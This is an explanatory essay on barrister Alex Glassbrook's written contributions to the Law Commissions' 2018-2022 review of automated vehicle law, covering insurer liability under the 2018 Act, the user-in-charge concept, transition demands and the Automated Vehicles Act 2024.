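# Alex Glassbrook on the Law Commissions' review of automated vehicles, 2018 to 2022

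## The review of 2018 to 2022 and Glassbrook's part in it

Alex Glassbrook is an English barrister who specialises in the law of road vehicles and their technology. Between 2018 and 2022 he took part in a review of the law on automated vehicles, which can drive themselves for at least part of a journey without anyone controlling or monitoring them. Two independent law reform bodies, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission (together, the Law Commissions), ran the review at the government's request. Parliament later based the regulatory scheme in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (the 2024 Act) on their recommendations.

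Glassbrook made two main written contributions. In 2019 he submitted his own paper on civil liability, the law on who must compensate the victim of a crash. In March 2021 he led a team of three barristers who wrote a response for the Bar Council, which represents about 17,000 barristers in England and Wales.

Glassbrook became a barrister in 1995, after a first degree in English literature, and practises from Temple Garden Chambers in London. According to his Legal 500 directory entry, *Alexander Glassbrook*, he handles serious injury cases and motor insurance disputes, including work against fraudulent claims, alongside vehicle technology. He worked on injury cases before he worked on technology. In an interview about his most recent book, Bloomsbury Professional's *Q & A with Alex Glassbrook*, he traced his interest to clients with life-changing injuries from road collisions and to the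 wish to find ways of making vehicles safer. He also warned against assuming that gaps in regulation close by themselves over time. He gave the example of seatbelts, which the law required in cars from the 1960s but did not require people to wear until the 1980s.

In 2017 he published *The Law of Driverless Cars: An Introduction*, the first British book on the subject. It soon needed a new edition because Parliament passed the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 (the 2018 Act), which makes the insurer, or in some cases the owner, pay for damage caused by an automated vehicle driving itself. Five of the thirteen chapters in *A Practical Guide to the Law of Driverless Cars* (Glassbrook, Northey and Milligan, 2019) cover the 2018 Act, though ministers had not yet brought it into force. His co-authors, Emma Northey and Scarlett Milligan, are barristers at the same chambers. *Advanced, Automated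 and Electric Vehicle Law* (Glassbrook, 2024), a much larger textbook, was published in February 2024, three months before the 2024 Act became law. Its 648 pages cover compensation claims, criminal offences and public law. Since December 2021 he has also held an honorary senior research fellowship in road transport law at Imperial College London, where, according to Bloomsbury Professional's author biography, he teaches vehicle regulation to postgraduate engineers.

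### Why the government wanted a review

Road traffic law is based on there being a driver, who must keep to the speed limit, stop after an accident and take reasonable care, and who is punished for failing to. The Scottish Law Commission's project page, *Automated vehicles*, explains that vehicles that drive themselves do not fit those rules easily. The 2018 Act had dealt with one part of the difficulty, insurance claims, but not with criminal responsibility.

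The request for something more complete came from the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, a joint unit of the transport and business departments. The government had named the future of mobility as one of four "grand challenges" in its 2017 industrial strategy, and it wanted Britain to lead in the field. Work began in March 2018. In their first consultation paper, *Automated Vehicles* (2018), the Law Commissions remarked that neither had ever before been asked to adapt the law to circumstances that, for the most part, did not yet exist. Recommending rules too early might stifle the technology, but people might get hurt if they waited too long, so they decided to consult repeatedly and adjust as they went.

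In the terms of reference, the government asked the Law Commissions who counts as the driver of an automated vehicle, how to divide civil and criminal responsibility between a person and a machine that share the driving, and how to protect everyone else on the road. It did not ask them whether automated vehicles were a good idea, and it left privacy, cyber security and land use mostly to others.

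A consultation paper sets out the existing law, makes provisional proposals and invites answers to numbered questions. The first paper, published in November 2018, contained 46 questions. It covered safety testing before and after vehicles go on sale, civil and criminal liability, and the difficulty of turning road rules into a form a computer can follow, such as whether an automated vehicle should ever mount the pavement or edge through a crowd of pedestrians. The second, in October 2019, covered passenger services without a human driver, such as automated taxis and buses, including operator licensing, access for disabled and older people, and congestion. The third, in December 2020, combined the earlier work into a proposed regulatory framework.

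The first consultation paper drew 178 written responses, which ran to more than 2,600 pages. The second drew 109, according to PoliticsHome's *Responses to consultation show future for self-driving passenger vehicles* (2020), and the third drew 117, according to the Law Commission's *Responses to Automated Vehicles consultation paper 3*. The Law Commissions received 404 responses in all and held more than 350 meetings. They had hoped to finish by March 2021, but published the final report, with 75 recommendations, on 26 January 2022.

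Lawyers were among the largest groups of respondents to the first paper, and many of them made overlapping points, so Glassbrook may have had little influence even on a recommendation that matches something he wrote.

### One journey

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while the woman in the driving seat watches a film on the dashboard screen. There is floodwater ahead, which the car cannot handle. The film cuts out, a warning sounds and her seat vibrates. A few seconds later the car hits a van and injures the man inside.

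In an ordinary car, her driving would be the first legal question. She owed other road users reasonable care, and if she fell short, her insurer would compensate the van driver and the police might prosecute her. Here, she was doing nothing wrong when the trouble began. The signal may have come too late for anyone to act on it, or she may have ignored it, or grabbed the wheel and steered badly. A different party would be at fault in each case, and the older law had no settled way of telling these cases apart.

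The Law Commissions named the parties and events in a case like this, and Glassbrook uses the same terms throughout his work. The **automated driving system** is the hardware and software that drive the car. Its task is **dynamic driving**, which means steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and reacting to what is there. Insuring the car and securing its load are separate duties that software does not take over.

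The woman is the **user-in-charge**. She is in a position to take the controls and must hold a licence and be fit to drive, but she is not the driver while the system is properly engaged. Under the scheme in the official summary of the Law Commissions' final report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), she could not be prosecuted for a wide range of offences arising from the way the car drives during that time, such as speeding and dangerous driving. She would still be responsible for the insurance and the load.

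The signal to take over is a **transition demand**. The Law Commissions thought it fair to expect someone who has stopped watching the road to respond only if she can see, hear and feel the signal, and has enough time to work out what is happening around her. They cited reviews suggesting that ten seconds may be adequate, but noted that the time needed depends on many factors. The system must also limit the danger if she does nothing, at least by bringing the car to a controlled stop in its lane. A collision during those seconds is the hardest case, because the person and the system are both, in a sense, expected to act.

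A company, usually the car's manufacturer or the developer of its driving system, puts the car forward for official authorisation and is responsible for how it drives itself. The Law Commissions call this company the **authorised self-driving entity (ASDE)** in their final report. Before that, they called it the automated driving system entity (ADSE), so the older name appears in the 2021 response.

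If the authorities have approved a car to travel with nobody in the driving seat, or with nobody aboard, it is a **no-user-in-charge (NUIC) vehicle** when it travels that way. Anyone inside is a passenger with no responsibility for the driving, and a licensed operator oversees the journey. The same car might need a user-in-charge on the motorway and then park itself, with nobody aboard, in certain car parks.

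The crash raises two separate legal questions. The civil question is who pays the van driver. Under the 2018 Act, he has to prove only that the automated car caused the accident while driving itself, not that anybody was at fault. The car's insurer pays him and may then try to recover the money from whoever was to blame, including the manufacturer. If he was partly at fault, for example because he had stopped without lights, the rule of **contributory negligence** reduces his damages in proportion to his share of the blame.

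The criminal question is whether anyone deserves punishment. The Law Commissions wanted to take bad driving by the system out of the ordinary criminal courts. A regulator would work with the ASDE to find out what went wrong and try to stop it happening again. Companies could still be prosecuted, under new offences, for hiding or misstating safety information. But an insurer could well pay out in full for a crash in which nobody had committed a crime. Glassbrook's 2019 paper deals with civil law, while the 2021 response covers both civil and criminal law.

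### What Glassbrook wrote, and in whose name

Glassbrook's name first appears in the review in November 2018, in an appendix to the first consultation paper, where the Law Commissions thanked people who had supplied "thoughts and materials" during the writing. The list of academics and lawyers includes him and Lucy McCormick, a barrister at Henderson Chambers who later worked with him on the 2021 response. He was therefore in touch with the project before the public consultation opened. The appendix does not include what he told the Commissions, so it is not enough to credit him with any proposal in the paper.

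The 2019 paper is much better evidence. The Law Commissions' analysis of the responses, *Automated Vehicles* (2019), records that Glassbrook wrote it in a personal capacity. It quotes the paper three times, on contributory negligence, on causation (whether the vehicle caused the accident) and on whether to revisit the 2018 Act so soon. The full paper is number AV068 in the Law Commission's *Responses to the Automated Vehicles consultation 2018-19*, and Temple Garden Chambers (2019), in *Driverless Law*, offered a complete copy to anyone who asked. Still, the quoted passages are what entered the public debate, and they are short. The Law Commissions admitted that they had often taken only a few phrases from a response and had left out many arguments. The extracts give Glassbrook's conclusions but only some of his reasons.

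The Bar Council answered the same consultation separately, on 8 February 2019, and answered the second paper on 3 February 2020. Glassbrook led its third response, in 2021, but nothing found so far shows that he worked on the first two. He lists the 2021 response among his publications on his university profile, Imperial College London's *Alexander Glassbrook*, but not the other two. He also leaves out his own 2019 paper, so the omission proves little. It is more telling that in 2019 the Bar Council favoured a review of the 2018 Act's provisions on contributory negligence, while Glassbrook thought they worked. The Bar Council's 2019 answer was therefore not a statement of his views, whoever drafted it.

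Temple Garden Chambers' *Automated Vehicles* (2021), a notice from the week after the deadline, records that Glassbrook led the team responding to the third paper and wrote the response with McCormick and Adam King, of the chambers QEB Hollis Whiteman. The response, by the Bar Council's Law Reform Committee, is dated 18 March 2021 and addresses only the law of England and Wales. The team answered the Law Commissions' questions one by one, often agreeing in a single line and sometimes declining to answer because the matter was one for engineers.

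Three people wrote the 2021 response on behalf of the Bar Council, which had its own positions to maintain. At several points the Bar Council says that it agrees "as it did" when the Law Commissions asked the same question earlier, so some of the answers repeat positions it took before this team is known to have been involved. Glassbrook's co-author also took a public interest in the subject, and published her own commentary, *The Law Commission publishes Automated Vehicles report* (McCormick, 2022), when the final report appeared. As leader, Glassbrook presumably agreed with most of the response, and he may have agreed with all of it. But its arguments are the Bar Council team's, and an argument can safely be called his only if he made the same point elsewhere.

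He spoke for himself between that response and the final report. On 1 June 2021 his chambers, Temple Garden Chambers, announced on its news page *Automated & Electric Vehicles* that Joshua Rozenberg had interviewed him for BBC Radio 4's "Law in Action" and asked about claims under the 2018 Act. That September the *Journal of Personal Injury Law* published his eleven-page article on the legal routes that automated and electric vehicles had taken so far, and the chambers publicised it in *An A to Z of Automated and Electric Vehicle Law* (2021). From September 2022 he wrote about the government's reply to the Law Commissions, the Bill and the 2024 Act for AEVlaw.com, a blog he edits with Northey.

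## Who pays after a crash: the 2019 paper on civil liability and what followed

After an ordinary collision, an insurer usually owes the injured person compensation only if a driver was careless. The 2018 Act replaces this rule for automated vehicles. Glassbrook's 2019 paper was about how the new rule would work in court and whether Parliament should amend it before anyone had used it.

### How the 2018 Act works

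Under section 2, if an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself and is insured at the time, the insurer is directly liable for the damage. Its liability no longer depends on a driver having been careless. "Damage" covers death, injury and most harm to property, but not harm to the automated vehicle itself or purely financial loss. Some public bodies, such as police forces, may run vehicles without insurance, in which case the owner pays.

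Section 2 also lets the woman in the driving seat claim for her own injuries if the car was driving itself. In an ordinary car, compulsory motor insurance would normally cover the van driver's injuries but not hers. The Law Commissions explain in their final report that a single policy must cover both her liability as a driver and the insurer's new liability, so that nobody has to argue about which of two policies applies.

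Two provisions can defeat her own claim. Section 3(2) bars it if the accident was wholly due to her negligence in letting the car start driving itself when this was inappropriate, for instance by turning on a motorway system in a village street. Under section 4, the policy may exclude her if she failed to install an update that she knew, or ought to have known, was critical to safety. Neither provision affects the van driver. Two academics, James Marson and Katy Ferris, wanted section 3(2) reconsidered, according to *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022), the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's analysis of the answers to the third paper.

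Under section 5, once the insurer has paid the victim, anyone else who would have been liable to the victim becomes liable to the insurer. The victim should already have the money when the difficult argument about the software begins.

The 2018 Act does not cover vehicles that somebody still has to monitor, so it does not help people hurt by one. In the opening chapter of their 2019 book, Glassbrook and colleagues give an example of such a claim. A car of this kind is overtaking a cyclist on a country lane when the cyclist veers out. The person in the driving seat grabs the wheel, and a speeding car comes round the bend and hits them. The cyclist, the two people at the wheel and the manufacturer might all share the blame, and a judge would need evidence on reaction times, warnings and how quickly the car switches to manual control. Glassbrook and his colleagues foresee "a potential minefield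 of litigation". Claimants can still sue in negligence where the 2018 Act does apply, but they would have little reason to.

### Contributory negligence and the imaginary defendant

Under the ordinary rule on contributory negligence, in an Act of 1945, a court compares the claimant's fault with the defendant's. But an insurer has not driven the vehicle, and the law does not treat software as capable of fault. Section 3(1) of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, read with section 6(3), therefore requires the court to treat the claim as if the victim had brought it against someone other than the insurer or the vehicle's owner, and to treat the vehicle's behaviour as if it were the insurer's fault.

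In an invented example, an automated car hits a cyclist riding without lights at night, and her injuries are worth £100,000. The insurer is liable under section 2. To work out the reduction, the court imagines that she is suing somebody else, most naturally a driver, and treats the car's late braking as that defendant's fault. It then compares that fault with the cyclist's own. If the court finds her 25 per cent to blame, the insurer pays £75,000.

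The harder task is to decide how bad the car's behaviour was. Suppose its sensors could detect her from much further away than a human driver could. By human standards the late braking was a small lapse, and the court might put 60 per cent of the blame on her and award her £40,000. If the court imagines a driver who had all the information from the sensors, the lapse looks much worse. Her share might drop to 20 per cent, and she would receive £80,000. These percentages are invented too, but section 3(1) does not specify which driver the court should imagine. The law firm Allen & Overy raised the case of the unlit cyclist in its answer to the first paper, and thought the courts would be free to use the second standard.

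The Law Commissions had described this part of the 2018 Act as "counter-factual". Their 2019 analysis quotes Glassbrook, who accepted the label but was "not convinced that this is in fact a criticism", given how little anyone yet knew about how the systems worked. He wrote that the provisions "require deep exploration" but did work. He presumably meant that a supposition lets a judge decide what to expect of a real system after a real accident, whereas a drafter in 2019 would have been guessing. That is a fair reason for leaving the choice of standard open, but a weaker defence of the wording, since Parliament could have left the same choice open in plainer English.

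Of the 79 respondents who addressed the point, 29 thought the provisions clear enough, 31 did not, and 19 gave another answer. Most insurers agreed with Glassbrook. The Motor Accident Solicitors Society called the provisions "quite convoluted" but thought the intention clear, and the Forum of Insurance Lawyers warned that any amendment might be out of date before anyone needed it. Among the critics, the insurer Aviva thought the policy "could be explained much more simply", and Scotland's senior judges wanted a new provision written for the purpose. The Bar Council, unlike Glassbrook, wanted a review of section 3 alongside any reform of the 1945 Act.

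### What it means to cause an accident

The victim must also show that the vehicle "caused" the accident, and the 2018 Act does not make clear whether that involves any element of fault. The Law Commissions considered whether an insurer must pay for the damage when an automated vehicle, behaving as its designers intended, swerves to avoid a cyclist and hits a parked car.

The insurer must pay if "caused" has its everyday physical meaning, but probably need not if the word implies fault, because a human driver who swerved sensibly in an emergency would not be negligent. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders saw no reason to treat a machine differently from a driver making the same manoeuvre, particularly where a collision was physically unavoidable. Direct Line said it had understood that Parliament did not intend strict liability (liability without fault). Stewarts Law, a firm that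 argued for claimants, wanted Parliament to redraft section 2 to provide "true strict liability", because insurers could otherwise refuse to pay by arguing that the vehicle could not have avoided the accident. It added that proving causation could be slow and expensive for victims, and that similar difficulties had defeated many claims for defective products.

Glassbrook would have left the matter to the courts. He argued that causation is a legal issue, and a complex one when scientists are uncertain how an accident happened. It also depends heavily on the facts, so a judge looking back at a known accident is better placed than someone trying to predict accidents in general. He thought it "the more hazardous legal approach" to pretend to be certain before the facts were known. In his view, the 2018 Act went as far as it should. Its core purpose was to get injured people compensated, and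 more rules would only lead to more arguments about whether "non-human decisions" were reasonable.

The parked car is a difficult case for this argument because it is unclear what Parliament meant by one word. Evidence from a real crash would not resolve that, but Parliament could settle it in a sentence. If it does not, the owner of a damaged car will have to wait while lawyers argue the point. Glassbrook's remark about the purpose of the 2018 Act suggests an answer, though he did not apply it to this case in the quoted passages. If the aim is to pay victims without a debate about whether a machine behaved reasonably, the insurer should pay for the parked car.

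His argument works much better for another case, which the Law Commissions used in their final report. An automated vehicle stops unexpectedly, the car behind it also stops, and a third car runs into the back of the second. Whether the automated vehicle caused that collision may depend on how suddenly it stopped, how long the second car had been stationary and whether the third driver was paying attention. No rule written in advance would resolve every version of these facts.

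Of the 80 respondents who dealt with causation, 39 wanted guidance, 33 preferred to leave it to the courts and eight had no firm view. Insurers were far more united than they had been on contributory negligence, and 12 of the 13 who answered asked for guidance. The Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research, a motor safety body, argued that insurers could not price a risk accurately without knowing what they would have to pay for. NFU Mutual, another insurer, added that going to court would increase costs and delay, especially for small claims. Legal respondents were more divided. Nine preferred to leave it to the courts and seven wanted guidance.

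The pricing argument is serious because the 2018 Act depends on insurers being willing to sell the cover. But guidance alone would not have answered it, because Direct Line and Stewarts Law wanted opposite things clarified. Somebody would have had to choose between them, and only legislation could have made that choice binding on a judge. The Law Commissions decided in June 2019 that the 2018 Act "may be 'good enough for now'".

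### The 2021 response, and the disappointment in 2022

In the third consultation paper, the Law Commissions asked whether the provisions on both subjects were adequate for the time being, with a review once there was practical experience. The Bar Council team agreed. That brought the Bar Council closer to what Glassbrook had written in 2019, but even someone who disliked the drafting could easily have agreed. The team still found section 3(1) complex enough that it might need a review.

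It also suggested reading the section to mean that the court should treat the automated system as human when comparing its fault with a person's. The team did not explain whether the system should also be treated as having human eyesight. If so, the unlit cyclist in the example above is likely to get the lower sum.

Of the 58 respondents to this question, 38 agreed and five disagreed. Many of those who agreed still wanted guidance, and Stewarts Law repeated its call for strict liability. In their final report, the Law Commissions again called the 2018 Act "good enough for now" and recommended no change to either provision. But they hoped the government would act quickly if disputes began to delay claims or prevent insurers from pricing their policies.

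Five days after the final report, McCormick wrote that many people were disappointed that it did not clarify "two notoriously ambiguous provisions". She was describing the reaction of others, chiefly insurers and some claimants' lawyers. Ten months earlier she had co-written the response that accepted the same provisions as adequate. The two views are compatible, since a lawyer can think a provision ambiguous and also think it too early to rewrite. But her description of the drafting was much blunter than anything in the 2021 response.

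### Recovering the money from the manufacturer

An insurer can use the Consumer Protection Act 1987 to recover its money from the manufacturer. The Act makes the producer of a defective product liable without proof of negligence, but Parliament passed it when products were finished before they left the factory. The Bar Council team thought that software already on a car's computer at the time of sale was very likely part of the product, but that an update sent later over the air fell into "a grey area". If an update makes a safe car dangerous, the insurer may be unable to show that there was a defective product.

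The team found other gaps in the 1987 Act. Only consumers can claim for damage to property, and nobody can claim for damage to the defective product itself. Claimants must also sue within ten years of the product going into circulation, although cars scrapped in 2015 had an average age of 13.9 years.

Proof may be harder still. Scotland's Faculty of Advocates told the Law Commissions in 2019 that it is impossible to determine why a neural network, a kind of software that learns from examples, acted as it did. Several insurers wanted to reverse the burden of proof, requiring the manufacturer to show that its software was not to blame. NFU Mutual complained in 2021 that manufacturers had "war-chests" to defend such claims and could afford to prolong them, while a smaller insurer might have to give up.

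The victim has been paid by this stage, so the loss falls on insurers and, through premiums, on their customers. This made it easier for the Law Commissions to treat reform as less urgent. They proposed a review of product liability as a whole. The Bar Council team agreed because products such as medical AI raise many of the same problems, and 42 of the 60 respondents who answered also supported the proposal. Kennedys, a law firm, thought automated vehicles were distinct enough to warrant their own review, and others feared that a general review would take too long. The Law Commissions still recommended that the government carry out the general review.

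### Uninsured vehicles

Section 2 makes an insurer liable only if there is an insurance policy. When an ordinary driver is uninsured, the victim can turn to the Motor Insurers' Bureau, an industry body that pays such claims as a last resort. But the Bureau's agreements with the government require a claim against a driver, and a vehicle that was driving itself had no driver. The victim of an uninsured self-driving vehicle might therefore have no claim under either scheme.

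An owner could bring this about without being reckless. Kennedys pointed out that someone might insure a car with its self-driving function disabled and later start using it. The Bar Council team agreed in a single line that victims needed cover. Of the 73 respondents who answered, 65 agreed and nobody disagreed. The Bureau confirmed that it had no agreement with the government for these claims and asked who should fund them, suggesting that the company behind the driving system might contribute. In their final report, the Law Commissions recommended that the government provide equivalent compensation, and wanted the matter resolved before the government authorised the first vehicles.

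### How long to keep the data

An insurer also needs to know whether the vehicle was at the scene and driving itself. The person in the driving seat may have been watching a film, and the vehicle may not have detected a light collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. The Law Commissions therefore wanted a record of when and where the system was switched on or off, issued a transition demand or detected a collision. United Nations rules for one type of system provide for storing data for about six months, but people normally have three years to bring an injury claim.

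In 2019 the Bar Council favoured asking injured people to notify the police within a period such as six months, but did not want those who failed to do so to lose their claims. Many lawyers opposed any such requirement. The Law Commissions instead proposed in the third paper that the data be kept for three years.

The Bar Council team understood the reasoning but doubted that keeping the data was practical. It assumed that drivers would have to download the data and arrange server space for it. It worried about the cost, security and environmental effects of storing "vast amounts of data", and wanted advice from technical specialists before anyone decided how long to keep it. It also noted that some claims would arrive after three years anyway.

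The Law Commissions went further and recommended 39 months. The extra three months give the insurer time to ask for the data when a claim arrives on or just before the last day. The Commissions dealt with the practical objection by putting the burden on the ASDE rather than the driver, and by keeping the record small. It is a text file with around 5,000 entries a year, or about 16,000 over the whole period, which removes most of the team's concern about volume, at least for this minimum record.

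Privacy is harder to deal with in this way. The Faculty of Advocates doubted that keeping such data for years was a proportionate interference with private life, and the Bar Council team had suggested consulting the Information Commissioner. Keeping data for 39 months will also not cover everyone, because a child injured in England or Wales can usually bring a claim until the age of 21. The Law Commissions accepted that they could not provide for every claim. They also recommended a legal duty to give insurers the data they need to decide claims. The Bar Council team had supported such a duty, subject to safeguards for privacy and security.

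### An Act waiting for a vehicle

The 2018 Act applies only to vehicles on a list kept by the Secretary of State for Transport. The Act was not yet in force when the Bar Council team wrote its response in March 2021, and the team thought that automated lane keeping might prompt the government to bring it into force. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes this as technology that drives the vehicle in place of the driver on motorway-type roads. Ministers brought the listing power into force on 21 April 2021.

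Five years later, in May 2026, the government was still promising on its guidance page, *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain*, that the Secretary of State "will publish" a list. Until a vehicle is listed, section 2 does not apply to any crash, and victims must rely on the older law of negligence and product liability.

The Law Commissions had recommended replacing the list with their new authorisation procedure. Parliament set up such a procedure in Part 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), but the official text marks that part as "Prospective", meaning that it is not yet in force. The courts to which Glassbrook wanted to leave these questions have therefore had no case under section 2 to decide. The Bar Council team had also pointed out that section 7 of the 2018 Act requires the Secretary of State to report to Parliament on the Act's insurance rules. The report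 is due within two years after the first list is published.

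## The user-in-charge: the 2021 response on when a person answers for the driving

Under the 2018 Act, the injured van driver gets compensation without anyone deciding whether the woman in the driving seat did wrong, but a prosecutor does have to decide that. Glassbrook's team worked through the problem in the Bar Council's *response to the Law Commission’s third consultation paper on Automated Vehicles*, from the moment a car takes over the driving to the moment a person takes it back.

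### When a car is driving itself

The Law Commissions proposed that a car should count as self-driving only if nobody has to monitor the road, the vehicle or the way it drives. The person in the driving seat may still have to respond to a clear and timely transition demand. To explain the difference, the Law Commissions borrowed engineers' comparison with a fire alarm, which people notice without watching it. The Bar Council team agreed, and pointed out that the 2018 Act already defined "driving itself" in terms of not needing to be monitored.

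The team used automated lane keeping as its test case. United Nations rules require such a system to give at least ten seconds' warning and, if nobody responds, to stop slowly in its lane with the hazard lights on. The team thought it was unclear in the abstract when a driver would have to take back control, and there was little experience on real roads. It left the Secretary of State to decide whether to class the system as automated, but warned that the public was less likely to trust laws based on "numerous, overtly technical criteria".

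Of the 84 respondents to this question, 50 agreed with the proposal, many of them with reservations. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, doubted that anyone could regain awareness of the road within ten seconds unless they had already been partly watching it. It wanted systems with such short warnings to be classed as driver assistance. Others thought a car should count as self-driving only if it could move out of traffic by itself when nobody responded to a warning. The Law Commissions rejected a fixed rule because, on a motorway without a hard shoulder, it would hold the system to a higher standard than a human driver. They left regulators to judge each system, with a controlled stop in lane as the minimum. Lane keeping could therefore qualify, but only if the company behind it showed the warning was long enough.

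Some countries expect more of the user. Even without a transition demand, German law requires the user to react to "obvious circumstances", and French law requires a reaction to emergency vehicles. The Law Commissions rejected both approaches because they suspected that such lists would reflect what the system could not do, rather than what a distracted person could do. The Bar Council team agreed that the car must be safe without this help, but gave the curious reason that nobody should be allowed to use a system that its user cannot safely switch off. That requirement is sensible, but it does not protect anyone when the user is not paying attention.

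The final report kept the proposed test, and section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is close to it. A vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The vehicle must also be able to travel autonomously in a safe and legal way. Where a vehicle has to be able to issue transition demands, ministers must set requirements under section 7 aimed at making those demands perceptible to anyone who may legally sit in the driving seat, including people with disabilities. The team had supported signals that people can see or feel as well as hear, partly because some drivers wear earbuds and others have hearing loss they do not know about.

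### How safe is safe enough

A car that needs no monitoring may still drive badly. The Law Commissions offered three possible standards for its driving: as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through fault, or safer overall than the average human driver. The first is much more demanding than the last, because the average includes drunk, drowsy and disqualified drivers.

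The Bar Council team preferred the standard of the competent and careful driver. Courts had applied essentially that standard to people for much of the past century, and it had adapted as vehicles and traffic changed. The public also already understood it. The team accepted that full automation might eventually undermine a fault-based system, but not in the near term.

A court uses this standard to judge one piece of driving after the event, but a regulator has to assess a whole fleet, and casualty figures are easier to compare with an average than with an ideal. The team also recognised that if a system had to explain its decisions in human terms, so that someone could compare it with a human driver, it might lose some of its ability to drive better than a human.

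Of 89 respondents, 24 chose the average driver as the standard, 22 the competent and careful driver, and five a driver who causes no accidents through fault. The rest suggested variations or alternatives. Developers feared that a high standard would delay a technology that could save lives. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents and the insurer Direct Line thought the public would expect better than average performance. The Law Commissions concluded that the choice was political. They recommended that the Secretary of State publish a measurable standard, and thought the least anyone would accept was fewer deaths and injuries than human drivers cause.

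Section 2 of the 2024 Act is more specific. It requires the government's safety principles to aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and Britain's roads safer with those vehicles than without them. The team's preferred standard has therefore become a minimum, but the Bar Council was only one of many bodies that had supported it.

### Who is in charge

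The Law Commissions first proposed that the user-in-charge could be in the vehicle or "in direct sight" of it. The Bar Council team broadly agreed but thought "in direct sight" was unclear. The consultation paper explained that the phrase meant being close enough to read the number plate, about 20 metres away, without using mirrors or a remote connection, but in ordinary speech people can be in direct sight of anything they can see. The team suggested putting some of the paper's explanation into the statute.

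Of the 79 respondents, 37 agreed with the definition, four disagreed and 38 answered "other". Burges Salmon, a law firm, pointed out that a person may be able to see a vehicle without being able to see where it is going. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders could not think of a feature that needed the extension. Someone who parks a car by remote control is still its driver, while a car that parks itself in a suitable car park may be out of sight.

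The Law Commissions said in July 2021 that they would reconsider the phrase, and they dropped it from the final report. They reasoned that a person who has left a car may turn away and get on with her day, and that a signal on her phone is no substitute for a full warning. Section 46 of the 2024 Act accordingly requires the user-in-charge to be in the vehicle and in position to control it, but not controlling it. The team had noticed a weakness in the phrase but proposed to repair it, whereas other respondents gave reasons for removing it.

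Scarlett Milligan, Glassbrook's co-author on the 2019 book, raised a different problem in a separate response. She asked whether several licensed adults travelling together in a car without a conventional driving seat would all be users-in-charge, and whether it would matter if they had agreed that one of them would take the role so that the others could drink. She suggested that people might have to opt in before the journey, which would also create a record. Section 46 contains no such step. In a conventional car, the user-in-charge is usually the person in the driving seat. Under section 49, a person who climbs into the back keeps a driver's duties until someone else takes over or the system is disengaged. Milligan's question could still arise in a car with two sets of controls.

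Section 47 enacts the user-in-charge's immunity from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives. DAC Beachcroft and the accountancy firm KPMG wanted an exception for people who switch the system on in the wrong conditions. The Law Commissions feared manufacturers would then write long lists of conditions and leave users to decide matters such as whether rain was moderate or heavy. They thought the car should instead be unable to start driving itself in the wrong conditions. A user loses the immunity only if she deliberately interferes with the equipment, or knows that someone else has, so that the system runs where it should not. She might, for example, warm a temperature sensor with a hairdryer to defeat a system designed not to work in freezing weather. The civil rule in section 3(2) of the 2018 Act is stricter, because a user who is merely negligent in letting the car drive itself can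 lose her own injury claim.

### After the alarm

The Law Commissions proposed that, when the time for answering a transition demand runs out, the user-in-charge should again have a driver's legal obligations, whether or not she has touched the controls. Of the 80 respondents, 44 agreed and 11 disagreed.

The Bar Council team saw the logic of a final deadline, but asked what would happen before it. Suppose the alarm sounds and the user-in-charge immediately sees a lorry lying across the road, with eight seconds left before the deadline. If she waits, an injured person might argue that she should have acted sooner. The team thought her car's status as an automated vehicle might protect her or might leave her open to a civil claim, and that the courts might have to decide. It also asked whether missing the deadline would make her strictly liable or only create a presumption against her.

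In recommendation 48, the Law Commissions kept the deadline but did not make missing it an offence. If the user-in-charge misses it and the car parks itself safely and legally, she has committed no crime. If the car stops in a live motorway lane, she may be guilty of stopping there unnecessarily, and perhaps of careless or dangerous driving. Whether her liability is strict therefore depends on the offence.

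The 2024 Act settles the criminal part of the team's first query. Under section 48, the immunity lasts until the transition period ends, so the user-in-charge cannot ordinarily be prosecuted for how the car drives before then. But the immunity covers only offences and penalty charges, so the civil part remains open. An insurer will compensate other victims under the 2018 Act in any case, but a court might reduce the user-in-charge's own damages for waiting too long to take control.

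Kennedys, the law firm, had objected to blaming the user-in-charge where the car's emergency manoeuvre was inadequate. Section 48(2) meets much of that concern by letting her keep her immunity if the offence results from the car's failure to meet the requirement to deal safely with a missed demand to take over driving. Once she produces enough evidence to raise the point, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

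Parliament also softened the final report's approach, which would have made the user-in-charge criminally liable for anything the vehicle did after the deadline. Section 49 treats her as a driver who behaved as she did, and attributes the car's movements to her only if she caused them. A prosecutor would presumably have to focus on her failure to act.

### Taking over in a one-way street

Suppose the car turns the wrong way into a one-way street while driving itself. The woman looks up, sees the mistake and takes the wheel. She is now a driver going the wrong way, which is an offence however carefully she drives. In another version of this example, which comes from the third consultation paper, she takes over but cannot avoid a collision.

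The Law Commissions proposed a special defence for such cases. She would not be guilty if, given what the system had done, a competent and careful driver "could not have avoided the offence". The defence covers the first instant, because anyone who took over that car would be facing the wrong way. But suppose she then drives slowly for another 40 metres to a place where she can turn round, as many sensible drivers would. The defence might fail for those 40 metres, because a competent and careful driver could have stopped at once.

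The Bar Council team thought this test demanded too much. Competent and careful driving covers a range, because some people drive better than others and nobody drives equally well all the time. A defendant might have responded reasonably even if a good driver might have avoided the offence. The team wanted the law to give people "very wide latitude" when the system had created the danger.

It suggested, as one option, treating her as driving from the moment she took control and judging her by the ordinary standard of a competent and careful driver in all the circumstances, including the difficult situation the system had created. In the collision case, the court would ask whether she braked and steered reasonably for someone who had just looked up from a film. It could acquit her of careless driving even if a driver who reacted faster would have avoided the other car.

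The team liked the simplicity of this approach, but the ordinary standard only determines whether driving was careless or dangerous. Without a separate defence, the user-in-charge would still be guilty of offences that require no carelessness, such as driving the wrong way along a one-way street. The team's reasoning is more useful for defining the defence than for replacing it.

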